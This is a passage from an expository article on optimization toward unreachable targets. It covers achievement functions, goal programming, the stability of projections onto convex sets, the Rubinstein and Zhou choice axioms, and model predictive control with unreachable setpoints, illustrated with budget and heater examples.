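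Recent work gives similar bounds for other measures. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, derive one for minimizing the distance to a point beyond the ideal. For two equally weighted quantities, the bound is

$$K = \left(\frac{\text{greatest distance from the target on one quantity}}{\text{least distance from the target on one quantity}}\right)^{p-1},$$

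where $p$ is the exponent of the distance, 1 for the sum and 2 for the Euclidean measure. Suppose both quantities range from 0 to 10. Under the Euclidean measure, a target 1 unit beyond the ideal point on each quantity gives a bound of $11/1 = 11$. Moving the target 10 units beyond lowers the bound to $20/10 = 2$, and moving it 90 units beyond lowers it to about 1.1. Under the sum measure, the bound is 1 wherever the target lies. This explains why the distant target of $(100, 100)$ led to an extreme option: the farther away the target is, the more the Euclidean measure behaves like a plain sum.

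Neussel and Stein also work out how a change of scale affects a bound. Multiplying one of two quantities by 1,000, as in a switch from tons to kilograms, can make the bound 1,000 times as large. A nonlinear change of scale can remove the bound. Suppose a planner can cut the time per job from one hour towards zero, and each hour saved means losing one unit of something else. In hours, the trade-off is always one for one. In jobs per hour, the gain grows without limit as the time approaches zero, while the total loss never exceeds one unit. The efficient options are the same on both scales, but the trade-off has a bound only when time is measured in hours.

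### When a surplus hides a shortfall

Because the achievement function rewards a surplus, a large enough surplus on one quantity can outweigh a shortfall on another, even if the target is reachable. Suppose the target is $(6, 6)$ and the options are $(6, 6)$ and $(66, 5.5)$. The first scores 0. With $e = 0.01$, the second scores $0.5 + 0.01 \times (-59.5) = -0.095$, so the optimizer chooses it over the option that meets the target exactly.

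Wierzbicki uses the sign of the score to tell whether the target was attainable. If the lowest score is above zero, the target is out of reach, since any outcome that met it would score zero or less. But the lowest score can also be negative when the target is out of reach, as it would be if $(66, 5.5)$ were the only option, so the planner has to check each quantity separately.

Choosing a smaller $e$ makes such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. de Castro's *On Bivariate Achievement Scalarizing Functions* proves the basic properties of these functions, which earlier papers had quoted without proof. One result is that a function that rewards every improvement must rank some outcomes above the target even though they miss it. For example, if the target is $(6, 6)$, an outcome of $(7, 6)$ has to score better than the target. If the score changes without jumps, then $(7, 5.9999)$ or something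 still closer to $(7, 6)$ must also score better than the target, although it falls short on the second quantity.

Ogryczak and Lahoda avoid the problem by giving up smoothness. They minimize the largest difference first and use the sum only to break ties. The outcome is always efficient, and if some option meets all the targets, the optimizer never returns one that misses any. In their example with two costs, the first step leaves every outcome with a first cost of 1 and a second cost between 2 and some limit above 3, and the second step picks $(1, 2)$. However, this version has no trade-off bound. With a target of $(6, 6)$, where higher values are better, it selects $(5, 5)$ over $(4.99, 1000)$.

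De Castro also proposes letting the optimizer choose the target from a set, for example when several decision-makers disagree about what to aim for. In one example with two costs and three candidate targets, the largest miss can be reduced to 0.35 for one target, 1.21 for another and 2 for the third. The optimizer chooses the target with the 0.35 miss and the outcome closest to it. This finds the most realistic target, but when people disagree, it favors those who ask for little, because making a target easier always reduces its miss.

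### When the shortfalls can be equal

Ogryczak shows that minimizing the largest shortfall from the ideal point does not always give an efficient outcome with equal shortfalls. Carlos Romero, Mehrdad Tamiz and Dylan Jones had claimed that it does in a 1998 review of goal programming. Ogryczak accepts that the shortfalls are equal when there are two quantities and the feasible set is convex.

For example, suppose two departments share 200, and a third has a separate grant of up to 200 that nobody else can use. The feasible set is convex, and the ideal point is $(200, 200, 200)$. The treasurer minimizes the largest shortfall, at 100, by giving the first two departments 100 each. The third can then get anything from 100 to 200 without changing the largest shortfall. Awards of $(100, 100, 100)$ make the shortfalls equal but waste half the grant. The only efficient division among these is $(100,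 100, 200)$, which has unequal shortfalls.

Ogryczak set out the objection in a separate note, *Comments on properties of the minmax solutions in goal programming* (2001), which also gives conditions under which the two properties hold. Tamiz, Jones and Romero (2001) replied under the same title that his two counterexamples had little validity because they were out of context. The grant example is enough to refute the general claim, though their reply may be fair about how often the problem arises in practice.

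Ogryczak proves a narrower result that holds for any target. If some efficient outcome has the same weighted difference $a$ from the target on every quantity, minimizing the largest weighted difference leads to that outcome. An outcome that minimizes the largest difference can have no difference above $a$, so it is at least as good as the balanced outcome on every quantity. It cannot be better on any, because the balanced outcome is efficient, so the two must be the same. When the added sum serves only to break ties, it does not change the result, because no other outcome ties with the balanced one.

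This explains the treasurer's two worst-case divisions. No feasible division makes the shortfalls equal in money, so $(0, 50, 150)$ leaves them unequal. When shortfalls are measured in percentages, an efficient division makes them equal, and the method finds it.

When no efficient outcome is balanced, the tie-breaking version still reduces the largest shortfall first, but it treats the other quantities less evenly. Ogryczak compares it with John Rawls's principle of ranking societies by their worst-off members, then by the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose two plans have shortfalls of $(5, 4, 1)$ and $(5, 3, 2.5)$. Rawls's principle favors the second plan because its next-largest shortfall is 3 instead of 4. The tie-breaking version favors the first because its shortfalls have a smaller sum. With only two quantities, the two rules agree.

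A surplus can also distort the tie-break. In another of Ogryczak's examples, one plan misses the first of three targets by 1 and meets the other two exactly. A second plan misses the first and second targets by 1 each but exceeds the third by 10. The largest miss is the same, so the tie-break chooses the plan with the lower sum, which is the second if a surplus counts as much as a shortfall. Most people would rather miss one target than two. Giving surpluses less than a tenth of the weight of shortfalls favors the first plan here, but a surplus of 100 could reverse the choice again. Ogryczak's more reliable remedy is to minimize the shortfalls before considering any surplus.

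### The case for goal programming

Goal programmers consider the danger of waste real but easy to remove. González-Pachón and Romero say that critics in the 1980s were "making a mountain out of a molehill". They list several refinements, including tests for inefficient solutions and procedures that restore efficiency. The simplest, which they credit to Masud and Hwang, adds a final priority level that maximizes the total surplus over the targets. For the tied options $(7, 5.5)$ and $(9, 5.5)$, this level selects $(9, 5.5)$.

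That refinement works when the earlier levels minimize the sum of the shortfalls, but it is not enough after the worst-case measure. With a target of $(6, 6)$, the options $(4, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$ have the same largest shortfall and no surplus, so maximizing the surplus leaves them tied. The planner also has to minimize the sum of the shortfalls before turning to surpluses, and Ogryczak warns that skipping any of these steps can produce an inefficient solution. An extra level doesn't help if an earlier one penalizes surpluses. For example, $(5, 5)$ is closer to $(6, 6)$ than $(9, 5.5)$ is, so it wins without a tie to break, even though it is worse on both objectives. González-Pachón and Romero are right that the repair is small, but the planner has to know which measure the program uses to choose the right repair.

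Picking $(5, 5)$ over $(9, 5.5)$ is wasteful only if more of each quantity is better. If the quantities were drug doses with a recommended level of 6 each, an optimizer should pick $(5, 5)$, because it is closer to the target. Wierzbicki allows for this by treating such quantities as ones to stabilize, penalizing values both above and below the target.

Something similar applies to resources that the planner left off the list. A treasurer with 700 and requests for 600 may want to keep the remaining 100 in reserve. The reference point method would distribute it, because the division $(133, 233, 333)$ gives every department more and the function assigns no value to unspent money. Wierzbicki's 1980 paper suggests treating resources such as money and time as additional quantities with their own targets. If the treasurer adds the reserve to the list, spending it counts as a loss, and leaving 100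 unspent can be efficient.

González-Pachón and Romero also argue that in engineering design, where efficient solutions can be very unstable, it is sometimes sensible to disregard efficiency and look for a stable solution instead. For example, an engineer might reasonably accept a bridge slightly heavier than necessary if the lightest one would fail after a small error in construction.

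## Checking how the answer moves when the target or the options change

Departments revise their requests, and a treasurer may get a new budget or rule halfway through the year. If the optimizer minimizes Euclidean distance over a convex feasible set, revising the target never moves the answer farther than the target moved. A long series of revisions can still take the answer to an extreme, and removing options can change it much more than expected.

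### Why the closest point is stable

Let $C$ be a convex feasible set that is also *closed*, meaning that it includes its boundary. Every target $t$ then has exactly one closest point $p$ in $C$, its projection. If another target $t'$ has the projection $p'$, then

$$|p - p'| \le |t - t'|.$$

A closest point exists because the feasible set is closed. If the treasurer had to spend strictly less than 200, no division would be closest to the requests, because spending slightly more would always bring the division closer. The closest point is unique because the set is convex. If two different points $p$ and $q$ were both closest, their midpoint would also be feasible, and its squared distance from $t$ would be smaller by $|p-q|^2/4$.

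For the inequality, take any feasible $x$ and move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $p$ to $x$. The squared distance from $t$ changes by

$$-2\lambda\,(t-p)\cdot(x-p) + \lambda^2|x-p|^2.$$

If the dot product were positive, a small enough $\lambda$ would make this negative, and $p$ would not be the closest point. So $(t-p)\cdot(x-p) \le 0$ for every feasible $x$. Applying this to $p$ with $x = p'$, and to $p'$ with $x = p$, gives two inequalities that add up to

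$$|p-p'|^2 \le (t-t')\cdot(p-p') \le |t-t'|\,|p-p'|.$$

Dividing by $|p-p'|$ completes the proof, which is essentially the one in *Global Singularity Theory for the Gauss Curvature Equation* (2012).

In the budget example, when the third department corrects its request from 300 to 301, the awards move from $(0, 50, 150)$ to $(0, 49.5, 150.5)$, a distance of about 0.7.

The result also holds for weighted Euclidean distances, as *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) shows, provided that one measures both movements with the same weights. The weights must stay fixed, but they change with the requests if the treasurer measures shortfalls as percentages. With that measure, the awards were about $(71, 86, 43)$. If the third department's request rises from 300 to 400 and the treasurer keeps the old scaling factors, its award rises from 43 to 79. If the treasurer instead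 divides by the new request, its award falls to 19, because each unit of money now reduces the percentage shortfall by less.

If an optimizer counts only shortfalls and its options form a closed, bounded convex set, the list of shortfalls is unique and just as stable, but the outcome may not be. For example, when a budget of 700 meets requests for 600, the spare 100 can be distributed in different ways without changing any shortfall.

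### What the sum and worst-case measures lose

A measure guarantees a single closest point on every closed, bounded convex set if it is *strictly convex*, as *Convex analysis in normed spaces and metric projections onto convex bodies* (2019) explains. This means that the outcomes at a given distance from the target form a surface without flat parts. A circle has no flat parts, but the sum measure gives a diamond and the worst-case measure gives a square, both of which have only flat sides. A flat side can touch a flat edge of the feasible set at many points, which is why so many of the treasurer's divisions tied under the sum measure.

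Tied solutions can differ greatly. Friedlander (2005), in *Exact regularization of linear programs*, took 20 standard test problems whose constraints conflict and minimized the sum of the violations. He then looked among the tied solutions for one whose variables had the smallest total size. In one problem, the total size was about 1.4 million in the solver's original answer and about 82,000 in another answer with the same violation.

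His method is to add a small multiple of a second criterion to the objective. He proves that every linear problem has a positive threshold below which the added term only breaks ties. The planner usually doesn't know the threshold, but can solve the problem with smaller and smaller multiples. If the answer stops changing, the multiple is probably small enough. A treasurer who adds a small multiple of the squared shortfalls to their sum gets $(0, 50, 150)$ again.

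Even when the closest point is unique, it can move farther than the target. The builder with 120 dollars wanted 12 tons of sand and 9 of gravel, and the worst-case measure gave an order of 6 and 3. If the builder now wants 13 and 8, the order becomes about 7.33 and 2.33. Each target moved by 1 ton, but the sand order moved by about 1.33. Under the Euclidean measure, the order goes from 8.4 and 1.8 to 9.6 and 1.2, a shorter Euclidean distance than the target moved.

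*Symmetric orthogonality and non-expansive projections in metric spaces* (2016) cites results by Kakutani and Phelps that, in higher dimensions, only Euclidean measures guarantee that the projection never moves farther than the target. A planner with three or more quantities therefore needs a Euclidean measure, with or without weights, to have that guarantee for every convex feasible set. In simple cases, the extra movement under other measures can be modest. If the feasible set consists of all points within a fixed distance of the origin, and the optimizer scales a distant target back to the set's surface, the answer moves at most twice as far as the target under any norm, according to *Compact retractions and Schauder decompositions in Banach spaces* (2021).

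### Jumps on non-convex sets

Suppose the only options are $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, perhaps because a grant of 10 cannot be split. A target of $(10.1, 10)$ is about 10.00 from $(10, 0)$ and 10.10 from $(0, 10)$, so the optimizer picks $(10, 0)$. For a target of $(10, 10.1)$, it picks $(0, 10)$. The target has moved by 0.14 and the outcome by 14.1, a hundred times as far. With targets of $(10.001, 10)$ and $(10, 10.001)$, the outcome would move 10,000 times as far as the target.

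If the grant were divisible, the same revision would move the closest outcome from $(5.05, 4.95)$ to $(4.95, 5.05)$, exactly as far as the target moved. The treasurer's whole budget also switched recipients when a weight crossed 3, but the feasible set in that case was convex, and the sum measure caused the switch.

Every closed set that is not convex has such a jump somewhere. Bunt proved in 1932 that a closed set in Euclidean space gives every target exactly one closest point only if the set is convex (cited in Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2007, *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*). If the set is not convex, at least one target has two closest points. Moving that target slightly towards either of them makes that point the only closest one, so a tiny movement can switch the answer from one point to the other.

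The target at which the best answer jumps may be far from any the planner would set. Suppose someone wants to camp as close as possible to a spot in a round lake with a radius of 100 meters. The land around the lake is not a convex set. If the spot is 50 meters from the shore and moves a centimeter sideways, the best campsite moves about 2 centimeters. If it is 99 meters from the shore, the same shift moves the campsite about a meter. At the exact center, every point on the shore is equally close.

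*Shortest curves in proximally smooth sets* (2023) gives a general bound for sets of this kind, where each target closer than some distance $R$ has one closest point that varies continuously with the target. If two targets are at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the set, and both distances are less than $R$, the answer moves at most

$$\frac{2R}{2R - (d_1 + d_2)}$$

times as far as the target. For the lake, $R$ is 100 meters. For the indivisible grant it is half the distance between the two options, about 7.07, and a target near $(10, 10)$ is too far away for the bound to apply. On a non-convex set, a more ambitious target can thus lose a guarantee that a modest one had.

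### What greater ambition does

On a convex set the answer does not jump, but it can still change a lot. Suppose all three departments multiply their requests by the same factor $s$ while the budget stays at 200. The table gives the divisions under the Euclidean measure, with shortfalls in money and as percentages of the current requests.

| $s$ | Requests | Awards, money | Awards, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
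| 1/3 | (33, 67, 100) | (33, 67, 100) | (33, 67, 100) |
| 1/2 | (50, 100, 150) | (17, 67, 117) | (43, 71, 86) |
| 1 | (100, 200, 300) | (0, 50, 150) | (71, 86, 43) |
| 2 | (200, 400, 600) | (0, 0, 200) | (120, 80, 0) |
| 4 | (400, 800, 1200) | (0, 0, 200) | (200, 0, 0) |

At $s = 1/3$ the requests exactly use up the budget. As $s$ increases further, the requests grow but stay in the same proportions. If shortfalls are measured in money, the first department's award falls as its request rises, reaching zero at $s = 2/3$. The second department's award reaches zero at $s = 2$, and from there upwards the third department gets everything. If shortfalls are measured in percentages, the first department instead gets everything from $s = 4$ upwards.

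To see why, write the target as $R$ times a fixed list $u$. In the budget example $u = (1, 2, 3)$ and $R = 100s$. The squared distance is

$$|Ru - x|^2 = R^2|u|^2 - 2R\,u\cdot x + |x|^2.$$

The optimizer cannot affect the term $R^2|u|^2$. Dropping it and dividing the rest by $-2R$ shows that minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing

$$u\cdot x - \frac{|x|^2}{2R}.$$

The term $u\cdot x$ is a weighted total in which a unit of money counts 1 for the first department, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The other term penalizes large awards, which favors spreading the money. As $R$ grows, this penalty fades and the optimizer comes to maximize $u\cdot x$. If the third department gets all the money, the last unit it receives contributes $3 - 200/R$, while a first unit for the second department would contribute 2. These contributions are equal at $R = 200$ ($s = 2$), where moving money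 to the second department stops being worthwhile.

When amounts are measured as percentages of the requests, the optimizer ends up maximizing the weighted total $\sum_i x_i/t_i$, where $t_i$ is department $i$'s request. This total favors the department with the smallest request.

The direction in which a target moves away therefore matters as much as the distance. If each department adds 1,000 to its request, the requests become $(1100, 1200, 1300)$, but the awards in money remain $(0, 50, 150)$ because an equal addition favors no department over another.

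*High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (Woodstock, 2025) shows that if a closed, bounded convex set has no outcome farther than $\mu$ from the origin, the outcome closest to $Ru$ falls short of the maximum of $u\cdot x$ by at most $\mu^2/R$. Doubling $R$ moves the target twice as far from the origin and halves the bound. For the original requests, $\mu = 200$ and $R = 100$, so the bound is 400. The actual gap is 50, since the closest outcome, $(0, 50, 150)$, gives a weighted total of 550 and the maximum is 600.

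An optimizer still approaches the maximum when it minimizes the distance only approximately. *Robustness of the Frank-Wolfe Method under Inexact Oracles* (2026) extends Woodstock's argument to answers whose squared distance is within a fixed amount of the smallest possible, because dividing by $R$ shrinks that error as well. Many solvers, however, stop at a relative error, so the absolute error they allow grows with the distance. If departments request 100 million, 200 million and 300 million from a budget of 200, the squared distances of all possible divisions differ by less than one part in a million. A solver that stops at that accuracy may return any of them, including one that leaves the budget unspent.

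### Feasible sets that make the limit extreme

When flat faces bound the feasible set, as with a fixed budget, the optimizer usually ends up at a corner once the target is some finite distance $R$ away. Woodstock proves that a finite $R$ is enough for any bounded set of this kind. Friedlander's result, with $|x|^2$ as the second criterion, implies that the answer then stays at the maximum for every larger $R$.

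A department with even a slightly larger request than the others eventually gets the whole budget, which is the corner solution, if all the requests are scaled up enough. With requests of 100, 200 and 201, the third department gets the whole budget only if all the requests are multiplied by 200. But if two departments tie for the largest request, there is no single best corner, and they share the budget equally however much the requests grow.

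A rounded frontier is gentler. Take a disc of radius 10 around the point $(10, 10)$ and targets of the form $R(1, 2)$:

| Target | Closest outcome |
|---|---|
| (20, 40) | (13.2, 19.5) |
| (100, 200) | (14.3, 19.0) |
| limit | (14.5, 18.9) |

The answer approaches a balanced outcome but never quite reaches it. Near the point that maximizes $u\cdot x$, the optimizer can move along the curved boundary and reduce $|x|^2$ noticeably while giving up very little of the weighted total, which is worthwhile at any finite target distance. On a flat face, every such reduction gives up a proportional amount of the weighted total, so beyond some distance it is no longer worthwhile. For convex problems in general, *Exact regularization of convex programs* (2006) shows that a finite distance is enough exactly when a certain auxiliary problem has a *Lagrange multiplier*, which here means a finite exchange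 rate between the two terms.

On a non-convex set, a distant target can prevent an optimizer from choosing some efficient outcomes. For a target of $(R, R)$, the formula gives the extremes $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ a score of $10 - 100/(2R)$ and the balanced option $(4, 4)$ a score of $8 - 32/(2R)$. These scores are equal at $R = 17$, which is why the balanced option lost once the target passed $(17, 17)$. Maximizing a weighted total with positive weights would never select $(4, 4)$, because it lies below the straight line between the other two.

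If the feasible set has no bound in the direction of the target, there is no limiting outcome. For example, if the second quantity cannot exceed 10 but the first can take any value, the closest outcome to $(R, R)$ is $(R, 10)$ once $R$ exceeds 10. The optimizer meets the target for the first quantity, however large $R$ is.

### Removing options

A new rule can remove options without moving the target. Rubinstein and Zhou (1999), in *Choice problems with a 'reference' point*, ask which ways of choosing behave sensibly when that happens. Each way of choosing selects one outcome from any closed convex set $S$, given a reference point $e$ that may be inside or outside $S$. In one of their examples, $e$ is the agreed location of a project and $S$ is the set of feasible locations. In another, $e$ is the currently accepted theory, and a discovery shows that the truth lies somewhere in $S$.

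They impose two axioms:

- *Symmetry*: if $S$ is symmetric about a line through $e$, the choice lies on that line.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice does not change.

Their theorem is that only one rule satisfies both, namely choosing the point of $S$ closest to $e$ in Euclidean distance.

The proof starts with the case where every point of the space is feasible. The space is symmetric about every line through $e$, and those lines meet only at $e$, so the choice is $e$. Independence then implies that the choice from any smaller set containing $e$ is also $e$.

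Suppose the feasible set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, with $e$ on the near side. Let $y$ be the closest feasible point to $e$, and suppose the rule selects a different point $z$. If $z$ is on the boundary, reflect it through $y$ to get another feasible point $z'$. The segment from $z$ to $z'$ is symmetric about the line through $e$ and $y$, so symmetry requires the rule to select $y$ from the segment. But $z$ was the choice from the larger set and is still available, so independence requires the rule to select $z$. A similar contradiction arises if $z$ is beyond the boundary, using another feasible point at the same distance from $e$. The rule must therefore select $y$.

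Any other closed convex set that excludes $e$ lies behind a flat boundary that touches the set at the point closest to $e$. The rule selects that point from everything behind the boundary, so by independence it also selects that point from the set.

For the treasurer, independence means that a new rule changes the division only if it excludes the current one. A cap of 160 on any award leaves $(0, 50, 150)$ unchanged. A cap of 120 excludes it, and the closest allowed division becomes $(0, 80, 120)$. The distance from the requests rises only from 234.5 to 238.3, but the new division is at a distance of 42 from the old one.

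The angle condition from the stability proof explains why so small an increase can go with so large a move. If the old choice was $p$ and the new one is $q$, then

$$|q-p|^2 \le |t-q|^2 - |t-p|^2.$$

When the target is far away, a slight increase in the distance increases its square a lot, so the answer can move a long way. In the treasurer's case the two sides are equal. So the distance from the target is a poor guide to how much a new rule has changed the outcome.

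Independence also requires a fixed target, but an ideal point can move when the options change. For the outcome closest to the ideal point, Voorneveld and van den Nouweland therefore use a weaker axiom that applies only when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged. Suppose two non-negative quantities can add up to at most 10. The ideal point is $(10, 10)$ and the closest outcome is $(5, 5)$. If a new rule caps the first quantity at 6, $(5, 5)$ is still available, but the ideal point moves to $(6, 10)$ and the closest outcome becomes $(3, 7)$. Range scaling can have a similar effect even with a fixed target, because the ranges also depend on the options.

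Rubinstein and Zhou's theorem does not involve efficiency, as they point out. A location or a theory has no direction in which more is better. If departments request a total of 600 from a budget of 700, the axioms require the treasurer to grant exactly what they requested and leave 100 unspent, even if every department could use more. The axioms also require choosing $(1, 3)$ over the less costly $(1, 2)$ in Ogryczak and Lahoda's example with two costs and a target of $(0, 3)$.

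### Adding constraints one at a time

Rules often arrive one after another. Suppose that after each new rule, the optimizer moves to the closest permitted outcome and treats it as the target from then on. Rubinstein and Zhou ask whether any way of choosing makes the order of the rules irrelevant. Their axiom of *path independence* requires, for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that overlap,

$$f(S \cap T,\, e) = f(S,\, f(T, e)),$$

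where $f(S, e)$ is the choice from $S$ with target $e$. Applying both constraints at once must give the same outcome as applying $T$ and then $S$. Part of their motivation is that Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has this property.

Choosing the closest point does not have it. In their example, the target is $(0, 0)$, $S$ is the segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(n, n)$, and $T$ is the segment from $(0, 1)$ to $(n, n)$. With $n = 10$, the results are:

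| Constraints | Outcome |
|---|---|
| both at once | (10, 10) |
| $T$, then $S$ | (1.05, 0.06) |
| $S$, then $T$ | (0.06, 1.05) |

The segments meet only at $(10, 10)$, so only that outcome satisfies both constraints. Applying the constraints one after the other gives an outcome close to the origin that satisfies only the later one.

The order in which constraints are applied can change the result, even if every result satisfies both constraints. For example, suppose the departments request 100, 200 and 300, the budget is 200, and the third department's award is capped at 120. Applying the budget first gives $(0, 50, 150)$, which the cap reduces to $(0, 50, 120)$. The treasurer leaves 30 unspent because the second department's target is now its previous award of 50. Applying the cap first gives $(100, 200, 120)$, which the budget reduces to about $(27, 127, 47)$. Applying both at once gives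 $(0, 80, 120)$.

Rubinstein and Zhou prove that with two or more quantities, no rule satisfies path independence. They first show that such a rule would have to stay at the target whenever the target is permitted. Take three points $a$, $b$ and $e$ that are not on one line, with $e$ as the target. The rule selects some point $c$ from the segment between $a$ and $b$. Suppose that $c$ is not $a$ (otherwise, swap the names of $a$ and $b$). Impose the segment from $a$ to $e$ first. The target $e$ is permitted, so nothing changes. Imposing the segment from $a$ to $b$ then leads to $c$. The only point on both segments is $a$, so imposing them together leads to $a$ instead, and the order matters.

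The problem does not arise with a single quantity. If the target is 0 and one rule requires at least 3 while another requires at least 5, applying the rules in either order gives 5, the closest permitted value.

### Which requirement to give up

Path independence is the easiest requirement to give up, because the treasurer can get most of its benefit by keeping records. If the treasurer stores the original requests and every rule, and solves the whole problem again whenever a new rule arrives, the result doesn't depend on the order of the rules. Order can matter when only the latest division is kept, for example because each year's budget starts from last year's awards. Rubinstein and Zhou also consider letting the choice rule stay at $e$ when $e$ is no longer permitted. Path independence then becomes possible, but only for a choice rule that never moves from $e$, which doesn't help a treasurer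 who can't afford $e$.

Symmetry is a strong requirement because it implies that a surplus counts as much as a shortfall, and that one unit of any quantity counts as much as one unit of any other. Both implications are reasonable for locations on a map. But a treasurer who considers one department more important, or who sees no harm in exceeding a request, has good reason to reject the axiom. The reference point method violates it because it rewards a surplus.

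*Aspiration-Based Choice* (Guney, Richter and Tsur, 2018) presents a theory that does not assume symmetry. A person notices various options, some of them unavailable, and aspires to the best one. If that option is unavailable, the person chooses the available option closest to it, by a measure of distance that may differ from person to person. The axioms require consistent choices as long as the set of noticed options stays the same, and they allow unavailable options to affect the choice only by determining the aspiration. Almost any measure of distance satisfies these axioms, so an observer has to infer the measure from the person's choices before predicting new ones.

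There is some evidence that people choose this way. Guney and colleagues describe experiments by Farquhar and Pratkanis, who offered subjects two options and then added a desirable third option that nobody could have. More subjects then chose the available option that resembled it. A later experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found no such effect when the options were lotteries.

The order of events also affects people who take a past choice as their aspiration. Guney and colleagues consider a shopper who buys a lot of a product during a sale and can't afford the same basket once the price goes back up. The shopper then picks the affordable basket closest to the old one. If the sale price was low enough, the shopper now buys more of the product than before the sale, even though the price and the shopper's income are the same as they were then.

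Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to give up. The cap removed only outcomes that the optimizer had already rejected, yet the answer moved from $(5, 5)$ to $(3, 7)$. A supporter of ideal points could defend this move by arguing that the first quantity should get less because it can no longer exceed 6. But without this independence, whoever lists the options could change the result by adding or deleting ones that nobody intends to choose.

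## Steering towards an unreachable setpoint over time

A heating system has to bring a room towards its target temperature hour by hour, unlike a treasurer, who can divide a budget in one step. If the system cannot reach the target, it has to settle at another temperature, and it also needs a rule for what to do until the room gets there.

### Planning and replanning

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a standard method for such problems. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan some way ahead. It carries out only the first move, observes the result and plans again. A 2003 survey by Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,500 industrial applications, over 40 percent of them in oil refining (cited in Rawlings's 2013 talk *Model Predictive Control*).

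A *setpoint* is a target that the controller should reach and then hold. A *steady state* is a condition that the system can hold indefinitely with a constant input. A setpoint is *reachable* if some steady state within the system's limits produces it.

Suppose a room loses half of its warmth every hour, and a heater can add up to 5 degrees an hour. If $x$ is the number of degrees above the outdoor temperature and $u$ is the heat added, then the next hour's temperature is

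$$x^+ = 0.5x + u,\qquad 0 \le u \le 5.$$

In a steady state, $x^+ = x$, so $x = 2u$, and the heater can hold any temperature from 0 to 10. A setpoint of 12 is unreachable, although the room may pass through 12 on a sunny afternoon.

Setpoints can also be unreachable because there are too few inputs. A linear system with more outputs than inputs can hold only certain combinations of outputs, even if its inputs have no limits (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024, *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking*). For example, one pump that feeds two tanks cannot set the two water levels independently.

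Engineers have three main designs for an unreachable setpoint. In the standard industrial approach, a separate program replaces the setpoint with the best reachable steady state, which the controller then tracks. *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), by James Rawlings and four co-authors, describes a controller that keeps measuring distance from the original setpoint. Daniel Limon and co-authors introduced the third design the same year. At every step, their controller chooses its own reachable target and is penalized for that target's distance from the setpoint.

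### Fast on one side, slow on the other

All three designs bring the room to 10 degrees or very close to it, but they can take different paths. Compare a controller that minimizes squared distance from 10, the best steady state, with one that minimizes squared distance from the setpoint of 12:

| Hour | From 12, measuring from 10 | From 12, measuring from 12 | From 8, either controller |
|---|---|---|---|
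| 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.25 | 9.75 |

When the room starts at 12, the first controller turns the heater down to 4 and reaches 10 within an hour. The second keeps the heater at full power because the room is then at 11 after an hour, which is closer to 12 than 10 is. Over the three hours, its squared distances from 12 add up to 6.3, compared with 12 for the first controller. When the room starts at 8, both controllers use full power.

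*Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* describes this behavior as a fast/slow asymmetry. A controller that measures error from the setpoint returns to the best steady state slowly when the system is between that state and the setpoint, and quickly when the system is on the other side. In the table, the gap from 10 halves every hour on both sides, because full power is both the slowest way to cool the room and the fastest way to warm it. The asymmetry is that the controller uses full power to delay the return from above and to speed up the return from below.

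Lingering in the states in between is an advantage only if those states really are better. An extra hour near 11 degrees is worth having if the occupants want 12, but the extra heat is wasted if someone chose 12 only to make the heater work hard.

Amrit (2008), in *Economic optimization in Model Predictive Control*, puts a price on the difference. In his example the system follows $x^+ = 0.3x + u$, and the profit at each step is

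$$-3x^2 - 5u^2 - 2xu + 98x + 80u.$$

Profit is highest at about $x = 14.6$ and $u = 5.1$, but an input of 5.1 cannot hold the state at 14.6. The most profitable steady state is about $x = 11.2$ with $u = 7.9$. Because the profit function is quadratic, maximizing it means minimizing a weighted squared distance from the unreachable point. A controller that did this lost \$588.20 relative to earning the maximum profit at every step, while one that tracked the best steady state lost \$642.60. In a second test, where a disturbance moved the best steady state, the profit-maximizing controller lost \$48.72 and the tracking controller lost \$102.59. According to Amrit, tracking controllers "rush to the target" and so leave profitable states too soon.

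### Why the usual stability proof fails

To guarantee that the system will settle, engineers usually prove that the objective value of the controller's plan falls at every step until it reaches zero at the target, as a ball loses energy until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. A quantity that falls in this way is called a *Lyapunov function*.

With an unreachable setpoint, the cost never reaches zero. Each hour at 10 degrees adds $(12-10)^2 = 4$, so the total over an endless future is infinite whatever the controller does. The cost of a finite plan can rise as the room settles. For example, the cost of a three-hour plan is 6.3 when the room is at 12 degrees, 8.8 at 11 degrees and 12 at 10 degrees.

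The 2008 paper therefore needed a new method of proof. The proof covers linear systems with a strictly convex cost and plans that must end at the best steady state, with an extension to plans with a penalty on where they end. In 2011, Diehl, Amrit and Rawlings gave a more general proof by finding a modified cost that does fall. *Postface to "Model Predictive Control"* (Rawlings and Mayne, 2012) describes this "rotated cost" as a Lyapunov function for unreachable setpoints and more general economic costs.

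For the heater, we can rotate the cost by subtracting the 4 that each hour at rest costs and adding $8x - 8x^+$:

$$(x-12)^2 - 4 + 8x - 8x^+ = (x-10)^2 + 8(5-u).$$

When we sum this over a plan, each $-8x^+$ cancels the next hour's $8x$, so the only added terms left are those for the first and last temperatures. The rotation therefore doesn't change the ranking of plans that start and end at the same temperatures. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only at 10 degrees and full power. At full power, the total rotated cost over an infinite future is 5.33 starting from 12 degrees, 1.33 from 11 and 0.33 from 10.5, so it falls as the room settles.

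The right-hand side also explains the lingering. A controller that measures distance from 12 behaves like one that measures it from 10 but has an extra penalty of 8 for each degree of heating it leaves unused. This penalty arises only because the heater has a limit. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no binding limits, the rotated cost is the squared distance from the best steady state, with the original weights. Two controllers that use those weights then make the same moves, provided both plan to end at the steady state.

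This affects how to read Amrit's first comparison, in which he mentions no limits. His tracking controller penalizes misses in $x$ and $u$ separately, while the profit function also contains a cross term, $-2xu$. The controller's extra loss of about 54 dollars therefore probably comes from its weights rather than from the point it measures misses from.

### When it pays never to settle

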